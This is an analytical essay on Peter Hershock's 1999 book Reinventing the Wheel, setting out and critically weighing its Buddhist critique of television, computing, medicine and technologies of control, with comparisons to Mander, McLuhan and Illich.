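# Peter D. Hershock's Reinventing the Wheel (1999), a Buddhist Critique of Information Technology

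## The book, its author and the Buddhist ideas it uses

*Reinventing the Wheel* (1999), subtitled *A Buddhist Response to the Information Age*, is a work of philosophy by Peter D. Hershock. He argues that television, computing and other electronic media change how people attend to the world and what they want from it, whatever the content. He takes his standard of judgement from Buddhism, mostly from Ch'an, the Chinese school that became Zen in Japan. State University of New York Press published the 309-page book in a series on philosophy and biology.

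### Hershock before 1999

Hershock, born in 1955, grew up Catholic. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock* he recalls noticing at seven that although God was everywhere, he could not point to God anywhere. He calls this his first koan, the kind of question a Zen teacher sets because ordinary reasoning will not answer it. In 1978 he began to practise with a Korean Zen teacher. (The bookseller Fishpond dates his practice from 1982; the interview draws on his own account and is the better authority.)

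In 1994, while a doctoral candidate in philosophy at the University of Hawai'i, Hershock published *Person as Narration*, a long article on what Ch'an Buddhists take a person to be. He received his PhD there in Asian and comparative philosophy, according to AI & Faith. By 1999 he held a fellowship at the East-West Center in Honolulu, in its Asian Studies Development Program, which helps colleges teach undergraduates about Asian cultures. He later managed the programme, according to the center's profile of him, and in 2021 he published a book on artificial intelligence.

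Hershock wrote *Liberating Intimacy: Enlightenment and Social Virtuosity in Ch'an Buddhism* before *Reinventing the Wheel*, according to the publisher's page for the latter. AI & Faith's interviewer mistakenly calls *Reinventing the Wheel* his first book. Much of Hershock's vocabulary in the 1999 book comes from his study of Ch'an. He had already distinguished "sociality", conduct that people improvise together and that draws them closer, from "societality", conduct that keeps them in predictable roles under common rules. The 1999 book also uses "Liberating Intimacy" as a section heading.

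Hershock's interest in technology came from a trip to Bali in the mid-1980s, where he met children who could discuss American television series such as *MacGyver*, whose hero escapes danger with improvised gadgets. Bali is largely Hindu, but the children did not know their own tradition's Mahābhārata, the great Sanskrit epic, or the Bhagavad-gītā, the dialogue within it between a warrior and the god Krishna. Hershock came to see media technology as a colonizing force that took over consciousness as earlier empires had taken over land and labour.

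The episode is weak evidence, because it is a traveller's memory, retold by an interviewer decades later, with no indication of how many children he spoke to. The background is plausible. Hobart writes in *Live or dead?*, an ethnographic study of television and theatre in Bali, that few societies have entered the world of electronic mass media so abruptly. But the episode fits awkwardly with the argument that grew out of it. Hershock holds that no change of programme would repair the damage, yet the complaint that the children knew one set of stories and not another is about content, and a broadcaster could answer it by airing the missing stories. Television in Bali did take up the island's traditional theatre, as Hobart's study describes.

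### Interdependence, karma and suffering

His reasons depend on three Buddhist teachings, all of which are involved in an example from *Changing the Way Society Changes*, his 1999 article that draws on the book. In the example, someone steps in to protect a child from a playground bully. Hershock accepts that this intervention, which most people would call a solution, may end the incident, but he doubts that it resolves the underlying problem.

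Interdependence is the teaching that nothing exists by itself. Many people would accept a weak version, in which separate people and things affect one another. Hershock holds a stronger version, in which relations come first and we abstract separate individuals from them. He told AI & Faith that reality is "relationality all the way down".

In *Person as Narration*, Hershock distinguishes this view from two similar ones. Joanna Macy, who interprets Buddhism through systems theory, describes a person as a system that takes shape by interacting with its surroundings. Hershock objects that this still makes the person a distinct centre with an environment outside it. David Hall and Roger Ames, writing on Confucianism, hold that a person consists entirely of relationships, and they picture the person as a focus in a field. Hershock thinks this comes closer but still requires an observer outside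 the field who can tell one focus from another. He compares a person to a whole film, including all its characters, settings and soundtrack. What each of us calls "I" is like the voice-over narrator, who is only one element of the film. In the playground example, the trouble therefore lies in the relationship between the two children, which an adult doesn't change by pulling them apart.

The encyclopedia entry *Buddhist Perspectives* describes karma as the way people's experience comes to reflect their values, intentions and actions over time, rather than as the cosmic system of reward and punishment the word popularly suggests. Since people can revise their values, intentions and actions, no situation is fixed. Hershock's shorthand for karma is "experience-conditioning, intentional activity", and he stresses that it works as a loop. He compares it to a mango, which is the final product of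 one tree and the beginning of the next. People act on their values, the action produces a situation, and their next action starts from that situation. The adult in the playground has answered force with greater force. Hershock expects the bully to become either more subtle or more brutal when nobody is watching, while whatever the bullied child might have done to change the situation goes unused. He reasons similarly that a society that responds to its troubles with control becomes better at control and ends up in circumstances that need more of it.

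Hershock describes suffering (*dukkha* in the Buddhist texts) as a "narrative impasse". People suffer when they cannot improvise a way through or around their situation, so the same trouble keeps returning. Hardship or low social position alone is not suffering in this sense. A bullied child suffers because the bullying keeps happening and neither the child nor the bully can find a way for it to go differently.

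Hershock illustrates the point with an old Buddhist story. A young mother, Kisagotami, has lost her mind with grief and carries her dead child from house to house, begging for medicine. The Buddha promises to help if she brings him a few mustard seeds from a house where nobody has died. She finds no such house, and her mind clears. Hershock focuses on what must have happened at the doors, rather than on the usual moral that grief comes to everyone. The neighbours knew her, and would have asked her in and told her about their own dead, with names, dates and the particular ways each family was still troubled. Listening to them brought her back into the life of the village. He concludes that suffering is "never mine alone but always ours", and that she recovered through the relationships her grief had cut.

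Although this doctrine can sound like blaming the victim, Hershock calls it a "perverse belief" that karma means disadvantaged people deserve what they have. He argues from interdependence that nobody can draw a firm line between other people's karma and their own, so nobody has grounds for standing aside. He also grants that when people can no longer get adequate food, shelter, education or medicine, it is imperative to put that right. His prediction about the bully is weaker. He infers from the theory of karma that adult intervention drives bullying underground, but researchers could test this in schools, and he cites no such test. He also expects a lot of the child who has the least power in his example. He could reply that the child has more to offer than a protector supposes, but this will be true of only some children.

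### The two wheels and the plan of the book

The title plays on the idiom for wasted effort and on two Buddhist images. One wheel is *samsara*, the cycle of existence in which people repeat the same conflicts and disappointments. In an endorsement on the book's page, the philosopher Shigenori Nagatomo reads Hershock as arguing that Western assumptions about independence and control keep people on this wheel. The other is the wheel of the dharma, the Buddha's teaching, which Buddhists traditionally say he set turning when he first taught. According to the publisher's description, Hershock wants to reinvent the technological wheel and to set a new "wheel of the dharma" spinning. Hershock himself uses the image in his headings, where the first part has an "axis" and the last a "wheel".

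"Factual" in those headings is Hershock's term for what is the case, such as who owns what, who has which rights, and whether the fight has stopped. "Dramatic" is his term for how a situation matters to the people in it and where their shared story is going. Neighbours who settle a quarrel by lawsuit have a factual solution, but they may still be unable to speak to each other.

Hershock divides the book into three parts of very unequal length:

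| Part | Title | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The Axis of Factual Success: From Controlling Circumstances to Colonizing Consciousness | 1–6 | 3–104 |
| Two | Practicing the Unprecedented: A Buddhist Intermission | 7 | 105–136 |
| Three | The Wheel of Dramatic Impoverishment: The Crisis of Community in the Information Age | 8–11 | 137–288 |

The first part discusses technology in childhood, technology's supposed neutrality and its promises of a better life, and then colonialism. The "intermission" is a single chapter on what Hershock calls appreciative virtuosity, the skill of responding to each situation by valuing it and adding to it. He offers this as the alternative to control. The third part covers democracy, boredom, expertise, consumption and digital media. Hershock gives far more space to the criticism than to the remedy, which he returns to in the closing pages under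 the heading "So What?".

Only authorised library users can open the electronic edition of Hershock's *Reinventing the Wheel*, so much of what circulates about its argument is second-hand. The firmest evidence outside the book is the set of passages quoted word for word, most with page numbers, in Graham's (2000) two-page review, also titled *Reinventing the Wheel*. Hershock's own 1999 article refers readers to the book for parts of its case, but its subject is social activism. The fullest summary is a student paper, Thrasher and Mouradian's (2011) *Reorienting our Wheel*, which gives page references throughout. It is useful for locating cases and figures but less reliable on doctrine. For instance, the students write that in Buddhism individual objects are meaningless and suffering is inevitable, whereas Hershock emphasises in his articles that things have meaning through their relations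 to one another and that any impasse can be resolved.

### The thesis

Hershock's central claim, which Graham quotes from page xii of the introduction, is that the rapid spread of high-tech media is "adversely related to the ideal ...". He attributes this to "the way in which they tacitly reconfigure our awareness as such", rather than to the media's explicit content or their users' intentions. Some two hundred pages later he applies this to television, which he thinks deadens its viewers through the way it structures their conduct and captures their "attention-energy", his term for attention as a resource that people can give to those around them or lose to a screen.

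Hershock's later paper *Media, Markets and Meaning*, written for a Bhutanese journal, makes the link between attention and diversity clearer. The paper distinguishes diversity from "mere variety", which is how many different things there are. Diversity requires that the differences matter, so that people who differ contribute to one another's lives. Someone with a hundred television channels has a great deal of variety, but the hours spent watching take attention away from the household, the street and the surrounding land. Hershock regards attention as the basic resource for appreciating such places and adding to their value. As more of their attention goes elsewhere, people lose the capacity for relationships as well as the time for them, so their differences matter to others less often even though they have more ways to differ.

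In the same paper he concedes that content and intention also have effects. He accepts that studies have found strong correlations between violent media and social violence, and he cites propaganda in Hitler's Germany and American presidential campaigns as proof that the purposes of media users matter. But he claims that the media as a whole system may have far larger effects. This is consistent with page xii if content causes some harms, including violence, and something else causes the loss of diversity.

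That makes the thesis hard to test with the usual kinds of media research. Counting the foreign programmes on Balinese television would not test it, and neither would studying what the broadcasters hoped to achieve. Hershock needs evidence about how much attention people withdraw from those around them when a medium arrives, and whether families and villages decline as a result, even where the programmes are their own.

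## The case against technologies of control, from Hawai'i to the computer

Before discussing television, Hershock argues more broadly that technology has not given people the easier lives they hoped for when they adopted it. Thrasher and Mouradian quote his name for this failure, "the original broken promise". By "technology" he means a whole system of practices, values and social relations, of which any one device is a small part. He mainly criticizes a family of such systems that he calls technologies of control. By giving us more control over the world, they reduce our involvement with it. The students' example is household heating, which lets each family choose its own temperature only if it seals its house off from the one next door.

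### Faster travel and longer work

Hershock's simplest example is transport. According to the students, he states on page 52 that people in societies with cars and buses spend more time travelling than people who walk or cycle. This is probably due to what he calls ironic consequences, which he summarises in *Media, Markets and Meaning*, referring readers to the 1999 book for a full discussion. A technology solves problems while few people use it, but beyond some scale it begins to create problems that only it, or something closely related, can solve. For example, the first car owners in a town reach the shops sooner, but once nearly everyone drives, the shops move to the edge of town and people who used to walk to them need a car.

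Transport research supports about half of this. People in very different societies travel for an average of about an hour a day, or a little more, a regularity often called Marchetti's constant after the physicist Cesare Marchetti. Individuals vary a great deal, but if the average is roughly right, people use extra speed to go further, so faster vehicles have not freed their time. Hershock says they have taken up more of it, but they have not done that either. Travelling further also puts things like a better job or a hospital within reach.

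A second difficulty concerns the cause of the dependence. A review in boundary 2 online reports technology critic Paris Marx's argument that the car did not make a car-dependent society inevitable. Governments built highways, encouraged suburbs and neglected public transport. Hershock could answer that those policies are part of the technology, since he defines it as a whole system. That answer would preserve his claim but change its meaning, because a country with the same cars and different policies would then have a different technology.

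Hawai'i is the larger case, on pages 41 to 43. Thrasher and Mouradian report that after colonization the native Hawaiian working week rose from as few as twenty hours to more than fifty-five. Hershock adds that alcoholism and obesity are more common among native Hawaiians than ever before, and that tourism has stripped the islands. The students don't say where Hershock found the working hours, and the comparison sets a low figure for one period against a high figure for the other. The early figure also depends on what counts as work. Fishing and tending taro clearly count, but cooking, making cloth and minding children might not. Hawaiian commoners also owed labour and tribute to their chiefs. The working week may well have lengthened, but the size of the increase is doubtful.

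It is harder to say that technology lengthened it. Disease came first. Graham quotes Hershock as saying that germs carried by European sailors "killed off four out of every five native Hawaiians" within a generation or two. Estimates of the population when Captain Cook arrived in 1778 run from about 200,000 to 800,000 or more, and missionaries counted roughly 130,000 people in the early 1830s. Hershock's proportion therefore holds only if there were at least 650,000 Hawaiians in 1778, near the top of the range. The loss was enormous on any estimate, but machines did not cause it. Hawaiians then lost their land and government. A land division in 1848 opened the way to private ownership and foreign buyers, sugar planters built an economy on wage and contract labour, and in 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the monarchy with American marines ashore. A family that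 has lost its taro fields has to earn wages whether or not it owns any new device.

Ships, guns and sugar mills did make all this possible, and Hershock would say that colonial rule was itself a technology of control. But if conquest counts as technology, the example of Hawai'i cannot show how technology affects people who have not been conquered. Japan would have been a better example, because its textile workers worked very long days in the late nineteenth century under their own government.

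Hershock himself compares Europe with China. The students report from page 261 that the Chinese had black powder before Europeans did, and comparable literacy during much of the colonial period, yet did not go from country to country colonizing by force. He concludes that Western values drove colonization and that machines alone would not have caused it. China's Qing dynasty did conquer large parts of Inner Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which weakens the example. Still, the comparison shows that Hershock is not a technological determinist, since he thinks the same invention can lead to different societies.

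### Television and the supply of attention

Under the heading "The Imagined Neutrality of Technology", Hershock rejects the conclusion many people would draw from that last point, that technology is neutral and everything depends on its use. He gives the example of television, which "cannot simply be unplugged and given away to the Salvation Army" (p. 22). A family that gives away its set still lives among people who watch, under politicians who campaign for the cameras. In his later paper, Hershock describes this as a lack of "exit rights", since people who refuse a tool still cannot leave a technology that everyone around them has taken up.

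Hershock thinks people believe technology is neutral because they confuse technologies with tools. We judge a tool by whether it does its job for the person using it. If we judge a technology the same way, he argues in his 1999 article, we consider only the individual user and ignore what happens between people. By that standard, a television works perfectly if it gives each family member what they want to watch, even if the family has stopped talking.

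The lack of an exit from television shows that it affects even people who don't watch it, but the effects could still be good or bad depending on the programmes. Public sanitation also affects everyone in a city, and few people want to opt out of it. Hershock needs to show that television pushes in one direction, and for that he has to identify an effect that every programme shares.

Hershock argues that television drains attention-energy from the household and the neighbourhood, and that documentaries, public broadcasting and locally made programmes do this as surely as commercial ones. He puts American television viewing at 4.5 hours a day, and all media use at a third to a half of waking life. In that time people could have been cooking, mending the house, nursing the sick, making music or arguing about local policy. Because they no longer do these things, they have to buy substitutes,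 so they must earn more and they come home with less to give. Thrasher and Mouradian cite page 206 for the last step in this cycle, in which tired people watch television to "unwind".

People do spend these hours watching television, but Hershock assumes he knows what they would otherwise have done. Some would have listened to the radio, read alone or gone to bed. Others watch together and talk about it afterwards, as the Balinese children evidently talked about *MacGyver*. Researchers could get a better idea of what television replaces by comparing villages that differ mainly in when they first received a signal or how good their reception was.

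Hershock uses professional sport as an example of what people buy back. He writes on page 204, in a passage Graham quotes, that its popularity signals a dearth of drama in our own lives and "the successful commodification of both meaning and drama". On this view, a viewer whose own days have no suspense or shared purpose pays to get both from a team for the length of a match. News can work in a similar way. The students describe his example of a documentary series about a poor family in Bosnia (pages 89 and 90). Viewers follow the family for weeks and feel connected to it, but they do not suffer the loss if one of its members dies, and they can always change the channel. The Bosnian example is more convincing than the sporting one. Huge crowds followed chariot racing in ancient Rome, so a passion for spectator sport is poor evidence that modern media have emptied people's lives.

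Hershock connects these observations through the idea that media colonize consciousness. In Graham's summary, the media are the colonizer, our minds are the colony and attention-energy is the natural resource. Hershock describes the colonial method under the heading "Extending Control through Cultivating Dependence", and his later paper gives an example of how a market does this. Sellers persuaded households that the soap they made from animal fat was unhygienic, and offered them the chemical industry's product instead. After a generation or so, few people knew how to make soap and everyone had to buy it. Hershock believes the same thing has happened to amusement, meaning and the sense of belonging. He places this in a historical sequence in which markets commodified natural resources first, then labour, then information and finally attention.

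The analogy explains how people can lose an ability without anyone forbidding them to use it. It explains less well who gains. In Hawai'i, identifiable planters ended up with the land, but Hershock concedes that attention which leaves a village does not visibly arrive anywhere else, and says that the global market as a whole benefits. Viewers also turn on the television themselves, a freedom colonized peoples seldom had. Hershock's comparison of Western values with germs fits better, since an infection can spread without anyone intending it.

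### From tools to icons

Hershock thinks that television takes people's attention away from things, and that control also changes the things themselves, or at least what they can be for us. Michael Barnhart (2001), reviewing the book in *Philosophy East and West*, explains this using the example of a sledgehammer. Someone who breaks a rock with a hammer decides what size the pieces will be, so the result depends more on the person's will and less on the nature of the rock. The hammer also keeps the person at a distance from the rock, whereas someone handling the rock would feel its weight and grain. The rock becomes what Hershock calls an icon, a thing reduced to one fixed meaning or use, so it can no longer surprise anyone.

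He finds the clearest evidence in childhood. An infant will play with a wine glass or a keyboard in ways no adult would think of. According to Thrasher and Mouradian's account of page 170, a child first complains of boredom on the day she has turned everything within reach into an icon. She has as many things around her as before, but now she sees only what each one is for.

Icons bring a change in what people want. Hershock distinguishes wanting from desiring, and Barnhart reports that desiring includes some respect for the thing desired. Someone who wants company can put on a talk show, but someone who desires a friend's company has to allow for the friend being busy or in a bad mood. Technologies of control reward wanting, and Hershock thinks wanting reinforces itself, because people who get better at satisfying their wants also get better at wanting. Satisfying wants requires a steady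 supply of them, so people who are good at it stay dissatisfied and soon don't want what they have.

In support of this, Hershock's later paper cites research finding that, beyond some level, more consumption stops raising people's sense of well-being and may then lower it. Economists dispute the finding. Even if it is right, a levelling-off could mean that people get used to things, and only a decline would be evidence for the spiral Hershock describes.

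According to Barnhart, the process ends in narcissism and nihilism. The more of my world I control, the more it reflects what I want, and I become narcissistic because there is little else to see. This leads to nihilism because my wants give me no reason for having them. Hershock makes the same point by imagining perfect control. We would live like gods, with nothing to compel us, and so would have no reason to do one thing before another or to hold anything sacred.

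This is persuasive as an account of a limit, but it is a one-sided description of what tools do. A mason learns by hammering where a stone will split, and a blow in the wrong place ruins the block. A microscope shows that pond water is stranger than it looks. Hershock himself compares good social change to joining guitarists who are already playing and shifting the music from within, which takes a guitar and years of practice. Such tools deepen people's involvement with their material. His argument applies to tools that remove the need for skill, and he would have to show that these are crowding out the others.

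It is also unclear how the user of modern media can be both a colony and a little dictator. Barnhart compares a person whose world consists entirely of icons to an absolute ruler who has purged every dissenting voice, which is the opposite of being colonized. Hershock answers that the two go together, because a society committed to control intensifies its karma "for both controlling and being controlled". For example, a viewer with a remote control spends the evening in front of the screen because they have complete command of it.

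### The computer

Barnhart treats the computer as the logical end of this process. A hammer has to strike a particular rock, but on a screen a letter, a bank account and a game are all small pictures that respond to the same click, so everything becomes a button to press at will. His review opens with two examples of what follows. The "techno-bore" buys a digital assistant to organise his affairs, and the device becomes his main concern. E-mail is supposed to put people in touch, but it brings so much mail that they either can't answer it or spend far longer answering it than they ever spent on letters. The e-mail example is the kind of ironic consequence that Hershock finds in transport.

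Hershock's chapter on digital media, "The Digital Age and the Defeat of Chaos", runs from page 229 to page 270. One heading contrasts calculation and narration as "disparate modes of world-making", and the next refers to a "digital defeat of analogy". Neither Graham nor the students explain the contrast, and the headings don't give enough detail to reconstruct it. In his other writing, Hershock uses "narration" in a settled sense, to mean the shared story that comes before the separate people in it.

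His related claims about computers are easier to establish. He holds that people can now change identities with very little effort. The students give the example of a user who takes on a new age or sex online within seconds, and they infer that such changes are easy because they have come to mean so little. In the later paper, Hershock considers the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without access to computers. He thinks the gap between users is more dangerous. Each user can make choices online in almost complete isolation, changing their own life without affecting anyone else's.

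That describes some uses of a computer well, such as choosing a film, but others badly. The volunteers who write Wikipedia, which began two years after Hershock's book, spend much of their time arguing with strangers who will not give way, and the result is useful to people they will never meet. The icons on their screens connect them to other people, whom they cannot control with a click. Hershock could still object that editing takes time away from the editors' own neighbourhoods, but this is the complaint he makes about television, and it does not depend on his argument about icons.

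### What Hershock adds to Mander and McLuhan

Several of these ideas were in print long before 1999. Jerry Mander (1978), who had spent fifteen years in advertising and public relations, attacks "The Illusion of Neutral Technology" in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* and titles his second argument "The Colonization of Experience". He argues that a technology determines in advance who will use it and for what. Armies, he says, need people who are good at fighting and winning, so pacifist generals will always be rare and it is useless to ask for more of them. Nuclear power requires a technical and military elite because a small group of ordinary people cannot run a reactor.

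Mander was also early to consider how much time people spent watching television. In his introduction, which Mother Earth News reprinted, he cites figures from the early 1970s showing that the average American watched for nearly four hours a day, about half of an adult's time outside work and sleep. He concludes that Americans had become the first people to replace direct experience of the world with a processed version.

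The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had gone further in separating a medium from its content. His slogan "the medium is the message" means that what matters about a medium is the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings into human life, regardless of its content. Thrasher and Mouradian see a similar idea in Hershock's remark on page 281 that each of our technological "victories" produces a cleverer opponent, until we no longer know what is hitting us. McLuhan also described technologies as extensions of the body. Mander objects that cars replaced the human foot rather than extending it, and Hershock's view of control is close to Mander's.

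Hershock differs from Mander most clearly over what television damages. Much of Mander's case concerns what the medium can convey. He describes a four-minute news report on the Hopi of Black Mesa, Arizona, some of whose elders opposed mining on their land. The crew was sympathetic and, he thinks, did about as well as anyone could, but the elders came across as tragic and a little silly. Television could not convey their sense of the land, though Mander could have used the same four minutes to sell a car. A better medium might escape this criticism, but Hershock's would still apply, because even a perfect film about the Hopi would take just as much attention from the viewer's own street.

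They also disagree about who is responsible and what to do. Mander argues that television inevitably serves the powerful people who control it and cannot be reformed, so society must get rid of it. Hershock blames values that viewers share with broadcasters. He does not recommend abolition, and compares leaping off the "technological juggernaut" to jumping out of a car at highway speed. He wants people to change their habits of attention, partly through meditation. He shares Mander's denial that technology is neutral. His own contribution is an account of attention as something people owe to one another and a theory of why satisfying wants creates more of them.

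### Content and use

Graham objects from his own experience. He once lived in a small community where relationships came before individuality, and alcohol and a few dominant people shaped life for everyone else. He writes that the media may carry destructive germs, but they also carry information that lets people greatly improve their lives. For someone in his position, attention to the world outside the village was worthwhile.

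Hershock addresses a political form of this objection in his 1999 article. He grants that the media were indispensable to women's suffrage, trade unions and civil rights. But the printing and photography that helped women win the vote also spread ideal body images, which he links to eating disorders and mass spending on cosmetics. Black American athletes used the televised 1968 Olympics to protest racism, and thirty years later, he says, the world spent more on television advertising than on primary and secondary education. This comparison is almost certainly wrong, because American public schools alone cost more than $300 billion a year by then, well above what advertisers worldwide spent on television.

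A deeper problem with the reply is that body images and advertisements are content. If they cause the harm, regulators could restrict advertising, editors could print different pictures, and the medium would be as good or bad as what people put into it. Hershock answers an example of good content with examples of bad content, which is how his opponents think the question should be settled.

Hershock's argument from attention is stronger, because every programme takes up time. But what viewers do afterwards depends a good deal on the programme. A report on a plan to close the local school may send people out to a meeting, while a quiz show probably will not. Hershock counts the attention a neighbourhood loses during a broadcast, but he would also need to count any it gains afterwards.

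## The Buddhist alternative in medicine and drug policy, and the book's reception

### Medicine

Hershock uses healing to develop his alternative to control (pages 116 to 125). Thrasher and Mouradian report his example of a cyclist who crashes while riding inattentively and breaks an arm. A doctor can set the bone, but if only the arm heals, the cyclist will keep riding carelessly. Hershock therefore treats health as a property of the whole situation, including the rider's state of mind.

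Hershock gives a fuller example in *Buddhism in the Public Sphere* (2006), in which a girl plays soccer on a hot day until she is dangerously dehydrated. The usual treatment replaces her fluids and salts. Hershock asks why she did not stop to drink. She may have been about to beat an old rival, punishing her body because of a quarrel with her father, or obeying a coach who believes in the value of pain. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the coach or the father may have as much to learn as she does. Hershock thinks healing should leave people more attentive and more capable than before the illness.

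This approach suits injuries that someone could have avoided. It is much less useful to a child with leukaemia, whose habits did not cause the disease. Yet Hershock writes that all illness is to some degree karmic. Even in the cyclist's case, attention is only one possible remedy. The Dutch build separate cycle paths, which protect careless riders as well as careful ones.

Hershock's larger charge is that institutionalized medicine brings on "a recession of responsive resources" in the population it serves (p. 121, quoted by Graham). He means that people who can always consult a professional stop learning to look after themselves and one another. His 2006 book credits much of this thinking to Ivan Illich, the priest and social critic who argued in the 1970s that medicine produces illness once it grows beyond a certain scale. In support, Hershock cites an estimate that medical treatment killed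 250,000 Americans a year, which would make it the third leading cause of death. Other estimates of preventable deaths are far lower. In any case, such figures show that hospitals harm some patients, not that communities have forgotten how to care for the sick.

Hershock also follows Illich in crediting sanitation, more than medical treatment, with the rise in life expectancy. This is awkward for his critique of technologies of control, because a sewer system is clearly one of them. Engineers run it, and it works best when nobody else has to think about it.

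Hershock disagrees with Illich about the remedy. Illich wanted to limit the growth of institutional medicine, and critics objected that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce such limits. Hershock agrees that such limits would keep control at the centre of health care. He proposes judging a health system by whether people become better at assessing and dealing with their own health problems.

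Researchers could measure that, but it should not be the only measure. As American births moved from home to hospital in the first half of the twentieth century, many neighbourhoods lost the midwives and experienced older women who had attended them. Maternal deaths fell from roughly 600 per 100,000 births in the mid-1930s to about 80 in 1950, largely because doctors could now treat infections and replace lost blood. Few mothers would have wanted to go back, even though their communities had lost a skill. Some treatments improve both health and skill. People with diabetes who test their own blood sugar learn how meals and exercise affect it, and can manage with less help from a clinic.

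### "Just Say No"

Hershock makes a similar argument about "Just Say No", the slogan of the anti-drug campaign Nancy Reagan promoted in the United States in the 1980s. The campaign assumed that people have the freedom and will to refuse drugs. In Thrasher and Mouradian's account of pages 150 to 152, Hershock objects that drug users are already trying to exercise control, since a drug lets them feel what they want when they want. The campaign therefore offers them one kind of control as a cure for another, and does not address why they wanted to feel different.

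His companion example is an office worker with clinical depression who can no longer find meaning in his life. A psychiatrist prescribes medication that keeps the depression "under control", and the man returns to the same surroundings. Hershock has a point if treatment stops there. But a man too depressed to get out of bed cannot look for better work or repair a friendship, and the medication may allow him to begin.

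Evaluations of D.A.R.E., the American school programme in which police officers taught children to resist drugs, found little or no lasting effect on drug use. This gives Hershock some support but does not establish his explanation. Most of the children had never taken a drug, so they had no chemical control to give up, and many people first try drugs out of curiosity or because their friends do.

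American soldiers in Vietnam provide better evidence that addiction depends on the situation. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about one in five enlisted men had been addicted to narcotics there, but only about one in twenty of those men relapsed in their first year at home. This is hard to explain by willpower. However, the soldiers' situation changed because the army flew them home, which in Hershock's terms is a factual change rather than a dramatic one.

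Alcoholics Anonymous comes closer to what he has in mind. Its members begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol, and they stay sober partly by helping other drinkers. Trials suggest that programmes based on its twelve steps keep people abstinent at least as well as other established treatments. Giving up the claim to control and contributing to a group can evidently help with addiction, although members still have to say no to a drink.

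### Appreciative virtuosity and meditation

Hershock's term "appreciative virtuosity" uses both senses of "appreciate", to value something and to rise in value. People appreciate a situation when they attend to it in a way that makes it worth more to everyone involved. Freedom, for him, therefore depends on what a person can contribute, so someone with many options and nothing to offer is not very free. *Zen and the Art of Doughnut Economics*, Peter Doran's conference paper on consumerism, quotes Hershock's definition of Buddhist freedom as "virtuosity in the art of contributing" (pp. 115–116).

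The working rule, on page 113, is a Ch'an maxim to accord with the situation and respond as needed. Habit is the main obstacle to following it. Hershock points out that Americans look left before stepping off a kerb, which is dangerous in Japan, where the nearest traffic comes from the right. Habits in how we treat people are harder to notice. If a man always turns down help, his friends eventually feel they have nothing to offer him.

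The maxim gives people no way to work out what a situation needs. A skilled confidence trickster also improvises and pays close attention to people. Hershock would exclude the trickster, because he wants people to move their shared situation away from suffering, but honest neighbours can still disagree about whether a village needs a bypass. In his 1999 article, Hershock accepts that people will dispute what makes a life more meaningful. He answers that meaning lies in how people take part in each other's lives and is not something waiting to be found, but this does not give the neighbours a way to decide about the road.

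Hershock thinks people can train themselves in this skill through methods he calls technologies. Doran quotes his list from page 112: sitting meditation, mantra, bowing and guided visualization. These methods work on the values through which people experience their circumstances, not on the circumstances themselves. As meditators repeatedly withdraw attention from their usual thoughts and reactions, these weaken, and the freed attention becomes available for responding to other people. On page 280 Hershock calls meditation "an alternative technology" that "breaks down the cycle of our wanting". For example, someone who sits still until the urge to check the mail passes has not strengthened the habit by satisfying the want.

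Meditation can also serve the system that Hershock hopes it will interrupt. Doran, drawing on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, observes that mindfulness has been turned to economic ends and is valued for what it adds to output. This is a problem for Hershock, who denies that technologies are neutral. If the same breathing exercise can free one person from wanting and help another get through a longer working day, its effect seems to depend on how it is used. Hershock could reply, using his distinction between tools and technologies, that an employer who uses meditation this way has borrowed a tool without the teachers, ethics and community that made it part of a Buddhist technology. This reply is consistent, but it means that his alternative requires more than half an hour of meditation a day; people would have to adopt a whole way of life.

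Hershock offers this as an alternative to giving up technology. On page 271 he warns against leaping from the moving "juggernaut", and Thrasher and Mouradian explain the practical reason, which is that people cannot simply stop shipping food, treating the sick or helping the needy. A ban would also be one more act of control, as Illich's limits on medicine would have been. But legislators can restrict advertising or traffic without abolishing television or cars, and Hershock needs some reason to prefer meditation to such restrictions.

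### Can attention change a social system?

Hershock gives his reason in *Changing the Way Society Changes*, his article on social activism from the same year as the book. He argues that activists have succeeded by using the same values and technologies that created the injustices they oppose. They win rights for classes of people, such as women or workers, through laws that define each class and forbid certain acts. Officials must then enforce the laws, and others must supervise the officials. Property rights, one of his examples, allow peasants to own land, but they also allow corporations to patent plants and run enormous farms. He links the exercise of those rights to the decline of family farming.

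Hershock would begin by refusing to define people by what they lack. He thinks those who accept that they are simply "poor" or "subordinate" have adopted their oppressors' description of them and overlooked what they can contribute. He declines to prescribe the next step, except to say that people must take it locally and involve everyone concerned.

Hershock expects critics to call this politically naive and to say that it leaves existing inequalities in place. He replies that Buddhists regard every situation as open to revision, so they have no excuse for accepting the status quo. He also rejects the choice between reforming people one at a time and rebuilding institutions law by law. If relationships come first, people who attend to each other differently have already changed part of society. He compares this to a drawing in which one can see either a vase or two women, where the whole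 picture changes although the lines stay the same.

But the drawing changes only for the person looking at it. One of Hershock's examples is a woman whose male supervisor preys on her sexually. He doubts that outside intervention will change their relationship, and he may be right, but the supervisor can still dismiss her however differently she comes to see him. American women did begin with attention, when they met in Ithaca, New York, in 1975 to describe what had happened to them at work and gave "sexual harassment" its name as a public issue. They then needed the courts, and in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that such harassment could be unlawful discrimination. The ruling made employers pay attention to conduct that many had ignored, so in this case the law redirected attention as well as regulating behaviour.

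Hershock's best example of his approach is Sarvodaya Shramadana, the movement that A. T. Ariyaratne founded in rural Sri Lanka. Villagers decide together what their village needs and do the work themselves, and Hershock reports that other local projects grew out of this shared labour. He also praises the Thai activist Sulak Sivaraksa, who uses Buddhist teachings to question Western models of development. Sarvodaya is good evidence that poor villagers have abilities that development agencies overlook, but weaker evidence that attention can replace factual change, because the villagers gained public works as well as better relationships. Decades of such work also didn't prevent Sri Lanka's civil war of 1983 to 2009, although that is a lot to ask of any village movement.

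Hershock's case against television makes it harder to defend meditation as a remedy. A family that meditates may want less, but the society around them stays the same, just as it does when a family gives away its television. The shops will still have moved to the edge of town. Doran accepts this more readily than Hershock does, and writes that meditation can be only part of a collective change in consumer capitalism.

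By 2006, Hershock was making his point about law more moderately. He compares animal and human rights to medical treatment that prevents the worst outcome without making anyone flourish, and grants that they may be necessary. On this view, law sets a minimum and attention does what law cannot. This position is easier to accept than his claim in the 1999 article that change itself does not require power, and that people need power only to stop or define change.

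### Reviews and endorsements

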